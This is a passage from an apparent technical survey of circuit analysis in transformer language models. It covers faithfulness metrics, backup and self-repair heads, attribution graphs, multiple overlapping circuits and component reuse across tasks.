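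Preemption describes head 10.2 well, since ablating it causes a drop of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers. It doesn't describe heads 10.1 and 10.10, which contribute the same in both cases, or head 10.7, which partly suppresses the name movers' effect and suppresses less when they are removed. Another of Mueller's examples fits head 10.7 better. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a head can raise a logit and also trigger the suppression that cancels the rise, so removing the head changes very little.

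These cases show that a component can cause an outcome that doesn't depend on it. Some theories of actual causation, which concern what brought about a particular event, handle preemption by holding the backup fixed at what it actually did. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw was the cause. Gong and colleagues' freezing test applies the same reasoning to GPT-2 small. Removing the name movers causes a drop of 0.28 when the known backup heads can change their outputs, and 0.85 when they are held at their normal outputs. By this standard, the name movers do more to produce "Mary" in the intact model than a simple ablation suggests.

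This weakens the first step of the argument from redundancy, that disabling a discrete part removes its function. Two heads in an OR gate could be discrete parts, and the function would still survive the loss of either. Counterweights do count against independence, but one that follows the same rule before and after the ablation has kept its role. Head 10.6 would be more of a problem for the view that parts have fixed roles if it starts moving names only when no other head has done so. Even then, it could be following a single rule whose condition the intact model rarely meets on this task.

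## How much of a model's behaviour a circuit recovers

A circuit could consist of parts with fixed roles and still explain little, if the model produces most of the behaviour in some other way. Researchers usually check for this by testing the circuit's faithfulness, and on this test Wang and colleagues' 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. That percentage depends heavily on how the experimenter measures it, so it doesn't show that the circuit produces 87% of the behaviour and that the other 13% is still to be found.

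### What a recovery percentage measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this dependence. For the Mary-and-John task, the score is

recovery = (circuit's logit difference / model's logit difference) × 100%

At 100%, the right name leads the wrong one by the same margin in the circuit's output as in the model's. A negative score means that the wrong name leads in the circuit's output. Above 100%, the circuit's margin is larger than the model's, so a higher score is not always a better match. In that case, the omitted parts were on balance reducing the model's margin.

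The table shows a hypothetical circuit tested on two prompts. "Average first" divides the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. "Average last" divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's for each prompt, then averages the resulting percentages.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average first | Average last | Right name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 4.0 | 0.5 | | | 2 of 2 |
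| Circuit, mean ablation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 89% | 138% | 2 of 2 |
| Circuit, resample ablation | 2.0 | −0.2 | 40% | 5% | 1 of 2 |

The same circuit scores anywhere from 5% to 138%, depending on the ablation method, the order of averaging and the metric. Resample ablation lowers the score because the inserted activations carry information about other names. The order of averaging matters because the model barely prefers the right name on prompt 2, with a logit difference of only 0.5. That prompt hardly affects the average logit difference, but when it is scored separately, dividing by 0.5 turns a small discrepancy between the circuit and the model into a score of 200%. Under mean ablation, counting correct answers does not show the discrepancy on either prompt.

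Miller and colleagues found all these effects in the real circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and averaging last gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, at least when the researchers ablated whole heads. Ablating individual connections instead raised the score, and when the researchers also kept to the circuit's token positions, the median score across prompts was well above 100%. That result is awkward because it comes from the closest test of what Wang and colleagues proposed, which was a circuit of connections between heads at particular positions.

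Scores also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own preference was close to zero on those prompts. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made of connections should be tested by ablating connections. Other choices determine what the task is. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program for computing the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about each token's position. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces the information with identical information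 from another input. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods based on resample ablation against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly when tested against the circuit that resample ablation requires.

The lowest score on the scale also depends on the ablation method. In a task where Pythia-2.8B names an athlete's sport from three options, mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resample-ablating it gives 0%, because the inserted activations always come from an athlete who plays a different sport. A circuit that scores 0% under resample ablation may therefore recover no less of the model's behaviour than one that scores 33% under mean ablation.

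### Tests of published circuits

In 2024, two groups asked whether well-known circuits met stricter standards than a good average. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three tests of an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the intact model does.
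- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to it.

They tested two circuits in transformers with hand-written programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. One of those four was the Mary-and-John circuit. The other three handle continuing a repeated sequence (induction), naming the next variable in a Python function's documentation (docstring), and choosing an end year later than the start year (greater-than).

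| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that passed at least one test come from toy transformers, and the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. But the equivalence test is a strange standard, because it counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always did slightly worse than the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

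Shi and colleagues also used less strict tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the two circuits contain connections the task depends on, since a random circuit of that size usually lacks some of them. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of connections from outside it.

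Tests of whether a circuit was necessary gave less clear results when the researchers removed more of the model. When they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the Mary-and-John or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found for the 26 heads. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. The damage from removing a circuit therefore doesn't measure how much of the task the circuit does.

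Published circuits can also include unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs on which circuits fail. For each of three tasks, they ran the circuit on all million pairings of 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is zero when the two assign the same probability to every token. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. If the model were certain of a name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.6%.

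On the worst pair, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". The logit difference would miss much of this failure because it compares only the two names, and a circuit can score "Tiffany" above "Sean" while ranking another word above both.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this, but the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is usually a woman's name, and the replacement prompt contains only names usually given to men. The failures may therefore have as much to do with gender as with romance. Either explanation would mean that the circuit leaves out something that affects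 the model's choice.

The test was harsher than the original because the replacement prompt could mention a different place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is fair, since neither should matter if Wang and colleagues' account is right. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs.

More recent tests use larger models and automatic searches. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones and vice versa, so changing the input does not always make a circuit fail. But they also found that a common way of testing circuits keeps connections the search had not selected, which can raise accuracy by as much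 as 85 percentage points.

### A common benchmark

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which deals with this by testing every circuit-finding method in the same way, with a private test set and a public leaderboard. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component, which the benchmark uses to build the circuits. It then measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if even its small circuits match the model's behaviour.

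Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs had the best average result of the methods in the original comparison. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them one by one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. The success of filtering suggests that some of what a search includes is noise.

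A benchmark like this makes methods comparable by using the same ablation procedure for all of them. The results still depend on that procedure, and another could give different circuits the best scores.

### Attribution graphs

All of these circuits are built from attention heads and MLPs, which may each do many unrelated things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic instead built circuits from features, meaning units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

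1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training penalises imitation errors and discourages many features from being active at once.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and keep the original attention layers. This is the replacement model.
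3. For one prompt, fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. This is the local replacement model.
4. Trace influence backwards from the predicted token, through the features, to the tokens of the prompt, and delete the weak nodes and connections. What remains is an attribution graph.

Step 3 relies on a simple identity at each layer and token position:

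true MLP output = sum of the features' contributions + error

An error node holds the last term. It affects later nodes but has no inputs or interpretation, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. Including the errors guarantees that the local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, so this match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

The replacement model of step 2 is a real test because it has no error terms to correct its output. With a transcoder of 10 million features, its top prediction matched that of the original 18-layer research model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident. A transcoder with 30 million features had an average imitation error of 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, compared with 11.5% in the research model.

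Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name, credits each important node for the share of its input that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output, excluding any that starts at an error node. In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the unexplained portion accumulates across steps. If 80% of the input is explained at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% is explained from end to end.

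In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who built the method, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. By their own rough estimate, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures are easy to diagnose. When a user hid a request for malware behind scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal. In another prompt, the model had to complete a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph linked the answer to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model had attended to that word, because step 3 takes the attention patterns as given.

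*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled this second gap. A head's attention score is a product of what it reads at two positions, so they could expand it into a sum over pairs of features. On the "Sally" prompt, some heads matched features for names, specifically names of aunts and uncles. To limit the number of error nodes, they used features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, but this meant giving up the simple linear steps through the MLPs.

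To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter what roughly 3–10% of its heads responded to. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect the hydra effect, a form of self-repair, but did not study it further. The original graphs are poorly suited to finding such compensation because they show only active features, and a feature that would take over after an ablation may be inactive beforehand.

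Other groups have since extended the method to open models. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, added interpretable attention units to the transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The open-source library in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) works with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### What the missing part could be

The test itself may cause some of the missing behaviour, since Li and Janson showed that the inserted values can cause much of the damage. If a gap remains with replacement values that disrupt the model less, there are three ways to interpret it.

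If the gap exists because the circuit lacks some components, adding a few specific ones should close most of it, and they should also help on prompts that the researchers didn't use to find them. Wang and colleagues' backup heads did poorly by this standard, since including them hardly reduced the circuit's worst failures. The results for transcoders are more encouraging, because larger ones leave less to the error nodes, although the gains diminish. A direct test would be to train a transcoder on text with scrambled capitals and see whether interpretable features replace the error nodes on the malware prompt.

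The units of analysis may be wrong, in which case a circuit of the same size should recover more of the model's behaviour when researchers describe the same computation in different units. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness when a connection at different token positions is treated as separate units. Similarly, when Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, with the same total number of features, the replacement score of their example graph fell from 0.61 to 0.37.

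However, a better score doesn't prove that the model itself uses the units. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the layer-by-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version skips these steps, so if the model takes them, the graph with the better score describes the mechanism less accurately. Researchers can check for this by perturbing a feature in both the local replacement model and the original and comparing the effects. One layer later, the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

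Adding features to a transcoder reduces its error but can split one concept into many narrow features, which researchers then have to regroup by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features.

It's also possible that no small circuit captures the rest, whatever the units. Recovery would then rise slowly as the circuit grows, and the parts that matter would differ from prompt to prompt. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, gives an idea of how such a recovery curve can look.

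| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

A few dozen nodes account for most of the score, and each further gain takes many more. The behaviour seems to depend on a small core of nodes and many others that each contribute a little, so the answer may differ for different parts of the same behaviour. But this result comes from a single prompt, and the error nodes limit how high the score can go.

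Curves like this could help distinguish the three explanations if researchers drew them for several kinds of unit, on new prompts and with the same ablation. A sharp rise after a few additions would indicate missing components. If one kind of unit did consistently better and also predicted the effects of perturbations, the other units would probably be wrong. Slow curves for every kind of unit would favour the third explanation, though they could not rule out better units that nobody has tried. The benchmark's single number, the area under the curve, is less useful because a curve that rises quickly and then stalls can have the same area as one that climbs steadily.

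The methods also need a control for the third explanation. The hand-written transformers show that the tests can detect a small circuit when there is one. Researchers could also build a model whose computation is known to be spread over many parts, and check whether the same searches find no small circuit in it.

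## Different circuits that explain the same behaviour

Backup heads make up for damage, but a model could also be redundant without any damage if it contained two circuits that both run on every prompt and can each produce the answer alone. Such circuits would count against uniqueness, the claim that only one division of the network fits, whereas self-repair counts mainly against independence.

This kind of redundancy is hard to demonstrate because researchers check that a circuit is sufficient by switching off everything outside it. The test shows what the circuit can do in a heavily damaged model, but not that the intact model gets its answer that way.

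### Counting the explanations of a small network

In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

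They then tried to describe every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values match the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 consistent descriptions, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that carry the algorithms' intermediate values. To test a candidate set of neurons, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms had assignments of neurons that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

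The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so it may have fewer explanations per task than expected for its size. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

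Many of these explanations hardly differ. A working circuit with one idle connection added counts as a second circuit, and some descriptions of a neuron as a logic gate differ only on inputs it never receives. In one example, a neuron reads from two others that compute NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Its activations fit both an OR gate and a copy of the NAND neuron. The two descriptions disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination.

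An experimenter can force such a combination by setting the neurons directly, which rules out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, only B or both always gives the right output. The table shows the output each circuit predicts when X is 0 and the experimenter sets one neuron to 1.

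| | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit with only A | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only B | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Whole network | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network. A preference for the smallest circuit would have excluded it, because either neuron alone is enough. Two sufficient circuits can therefore be branches of one larger circuit rather than rival explanations.

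### Searching for circuits with little overlap

GPT-2 small has far too many possible circuits to check, so Chen and colleagues searched for alternatives deliberately. Their method gives each edge an adjustable number that sets the probability of keeping it. It then trains these numbers, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

loss = task error + a·(edges kept) + b·(success of the model without the circuit) + c·(overlap)

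where a, b and c set the weight of each term. The overlap term adds up the probabilities of keeping edges that an earlier circuit already contains and divides the sum by the total number of edges. The first search leaves this term out, and later ones use it to push the new circuit away from the old.

On the Mary-and-John task, searching with a penalty on overlap produced two circuits that ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits with an overlap of 18.5%. On other tasks, involving grammar and Python code, the penalised searches gave overlaps between 5% and 11%.

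However, the two circuits share many components. Each contains around 70% of the graph's nodes, and 64.2% of the nodes that appear in either circuit appear in both, so the circuits differ mostly in how they connect the same components.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits run in parallel in the intact model, but their measurements count against this. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names. A complete second mechanism should have kept the model working. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or other edges in the damaged model interfere with the second circuit.

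The standard for success is also low, since a circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues repeated the task with two other search methods, Edge Pruning and ACDC. Edge Pruning also trains a number for each edge, while ACDC goes through the edges in turn and removes those that barely affect the output. The repeated ACDC runs differed only in the order in which they visited each layer's heads.

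| Method | Setting | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Circuit must favour the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning | Circuit must match all output probabilities | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| ACDC | Removed edges carry zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC | Removed edges carry activations from another prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |

The circuits became much more alike when they had to match the model's full output, or when the ablation was gentler. Much of the difference between the first two circuits probably comes from combining a lenient criterion with zero ablation. But even under the stricter settings, about 70% of the edges found in at least one run were missing from at least one other.

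### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues next ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. These 11 edges look like a small common core, although the researchers take the result as evidence against one. Each circuit contains only about 3% of the model's edges and the penalty discouraged reuse, so an edge would almost never appear in all 20 by chance. The 11 edges also put the right name ahead more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero.

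An exhaustive search within this core found three edges that achieve 86.7% accuracy by themselves. They form a single path from the token embedding to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which in the intact model attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The three-edge circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the head should spread its attention evenly. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task using a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

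Chen and colleagues tested whether any of the three edges was indispensable by removing them from the full model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. This is puzzling because the edges form a single path, so removing one already blocks it. Removing the last two edges is also a smaller change than removing head 10.7 altogether, yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing that head improves the intact model's score. They used a different ablation, which might explain the conflict, but the result needs replication.

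When the search had to avoid all three edges, it at first found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It succeeded only after Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order. Splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. If every prompt begins like "Mary and John" and then repeats "John", the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can find it by position without detecting that a name is repeated. The split circuits therefore show that no edge is needed for these two narrower tasks, but not that the original task has no essential part.

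### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that tasks have several accurate circuits with little overlap. Their Theorem A.4 assumes that there are two sets of edges which overlap very little and make nearly the same contribution to the logits, and concludes that two accurate circuits can be made of those edges. The low overlap is therefore assumed. The accuracy is in effect assumed too, because the theorem also requires that no pruned circuit's logits differ from the full model's by more than δ, where δ is less than half of the model's margin between its top two tokens. Taken literally, this makes every circuit accurate, including one with no edges.

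The supporting lemmas try to show that suitable pairs must exist. They divide the possible effects on the logits into small boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall into the same box and have nearly the same effect. For circuits that keep s of E edges, the condition is

(number of ways to choose s edges from E) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where B is the largest effect of a single edge, and D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits measured on each. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP, so E is 156 for GPT-2 small and there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 100 prompts and two logits each, there are at least 2²⁰⁰ boxes, so the condition fails. The experiments use a finer graph with vastly more circuits. But for circuits of 1,000 edges and 1,000 prompts, the boxes still outnumber the circuits if one edge can shift a logit by as much as δ.

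Even when two circuits share a box, and so match each other, both could be far from the full model. The case for several circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

### Whether different circuits do different things

Two circuits can have different edges without the difference mattering. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their 75 copying circuits. In their task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five again, and has to produce the target. To find the circuits, they sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, added a fifth condition that mixed all the bands, and ran ACDC on three samples of words per condition in each of the five Pythia models.

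In the largest model, two circuits found using words from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Word frequency had a measurable effect, but drawing a new sample of words from the same band changed the circuit far more than switching bands did.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges selected in all five conditions and added those selected in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the other bands. The added edges help with copying regardless of the words. Circuits for choosing between "is" and "are" also mostly worked across bands.

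Circuits transferred less completely from common words to rarer ones than in the other direction. In the largest model, circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while those found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

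They also found that in every model above 70 million parameters, a common core of edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. This result depends on the majority rule, because the edges selected in all five conditions recovered only 14% in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. A majority core can include edges that some circuits lack, so it isn't a part that every circuit contains.

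Still, the core contains the right kind of components. In the largest model, the stricter core includes all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer, as induction heads do. This attention pattern is visible in the intact model, so it is evidence that doesn't depend on the search.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time, just as it did for swaps within a band. But they made these swaps in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how the model found it.

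A transfer test is useful only if it can detect circuits that work differently. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and looking up the answer in a memorised table. The first token determined which rule applied. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and lookup on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

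The control shows that the method can distinguish copying from memory, which give different answers to the same prompt. It doesn't show that the method could distinguish two copying mechanisms. If both worked on all words, their circuits would also transfer perfectly. Wang and colleagues' toy model would pass every transfer test despite containing two identical circuits.

Removing the circuits gives better evidence on this point. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of the 75 circuits from the model, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and to at most 0.44% for the other six, so no complete alternative kept working. The drop could partly be due to the misleading activations that resample ablation inserts, and the researchers acknowledge that only ablating several circuits in a targeted way could show whether the model itself has structurally different routes (degeneracy).

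The fourth step in the argument from redundancy is that several sets of components with little overlap can each account for the same function. This is well supported if the components are edges, but there is much less evidence that the sets are separate mechanisms.

The common test that keeps unselected connections, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, can hide even the difference in edges. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. The 85-point gain came from the stricter core of the largest model, which rose from 12% to about 97%. The test would also hide much of the difference between the two Mary-and-John circuits, which use many of the same components but connect them differently.

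### Every subset of twelve neurons

A single set of neurons can also contain alternative circuits for the same behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such an effect needs, using smaller models and sets of 12 neurons. A set of that size has only 4,096 subsets, so all of them can be tested.

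The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz took the neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone and inserted them into the run on the full question. When he patched all 12 neurons, the answer to the first step, such as "Simba", overtook the right answer on 28 of 32 questions across three models. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

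In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Yavuz identified these pairs by comparing the logits of the two answers, without checking what the model would write. More importantly, a subset of neurons that can overturn the model's answer isn't necessarily a circuit that can produce one. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, which alone can create separate subsets that each overturn the answer. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the margin between two answers by 0.6. If the right answer leads by 3, any six neurons can overturn it, so the 12 can be split into two halves that are each sufficient. If it leads by 5, overturning it takes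 nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap.

The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the general trend.

In another experiment, a set of neurons appeared important only because of how they were ablated. Qwen3-0.6B chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Here too, separate subsets each produced half of the full effect on most questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. They supplied a constant background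 that the model relied on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular country. Circuits found with zero ablation, including the three-edge one, may also contain edges that only restore such a background.

### Found or constructed?

A search like the one Chen and colleagues used adjusts about 32,500 numbers until a circuit gives the right answers. That is a form of training, even though the weights stay fixed. The search may therefore build a new mechanism out of the model's parts instead of finding one that the model uses. If so, finding many circuits for a task shows how flexible the search is, and the model might still have only one.

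The usual controls don't settle whether a circuit is constructed or is one the network actually uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit did better. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but a constructed circuit would also beat random edges. Testing on new prompts doesn't help much either, since a constructed circuit can generalise as well as a trained network does.

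*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a stronger control, which is to run the whole method on networks that can't contain the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, with the standard statistics of the time, found apparent responses to pictures of people. The equivalent for a language model is to randomise its weights. If researchers apply the same search to N random networks, the test is

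p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (N + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Comparing a trained network with networks that have random weights can change a result considerably. In one test, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* relies on earlier work with toy networks, in which even random networks had many incompatible explanations. This is a reason to suspect that circuit searches in language models have the same problem, but only weak evidence that they do.

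If the search also found accurate Mary-and-John circuits in a randomised GPT-2, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' circuits would be very weak evidence that the trained model uses them. If it found none, their circuits would at least depend on something the model had learned. The search could still have constructed them, because a trained model has heads that copy and suppress names, and a search can combine these heads in ways the model never does.

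To rule that out, researchers have to compare the circuit's predictions with interventions on the intact model. The three-edge circuit does badly on this test because it relies on head 10.7 to favour "Mary", while in the intact model that head works against "Mary". The copying circuits are more credible. ACDC removes an edge only if the output barely changes, which leaves less room for the pruning to create a new mechanism, and the induction heads at the core of these circuits already attend to the right word in the intact model.

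## Evidence for separable and reusable circuits

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tried to use the Mary-and-John circuit to predict how a model would handle a different task. They suspected that GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, would use the same heads to answer questions about the colours of objects, and it mostly did. Such a prediction would be unlikely to succeed if researchers had merely constructed the circuit. Reuse is also part of what makes circuits worth finding. If a model had a new circuit for every task, a full list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

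### Shared heads in two tasks

In the colour task, the prompt gives a solved example, lists three objects (such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues traced the circuits for both tasks with path patching. Both circuits begin with duplicate token and induction heads and end with mover heads, but they differ in the middle. The other task uses inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from a word. The colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads, which pick up which object the question is about and steer the mover heads towards its colour. Blocking these three heads from attending to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had no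 effect.

Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. The model's Mary-and-John circuit overlaps less with its circuits for two other tasks. It shares only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a later year, and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming a country's capital.

But both tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, so they may share some heads only because of this last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem. Heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language, but both kinds of prompt called for a yes or no, so the overlap may come only from the shared answer format.

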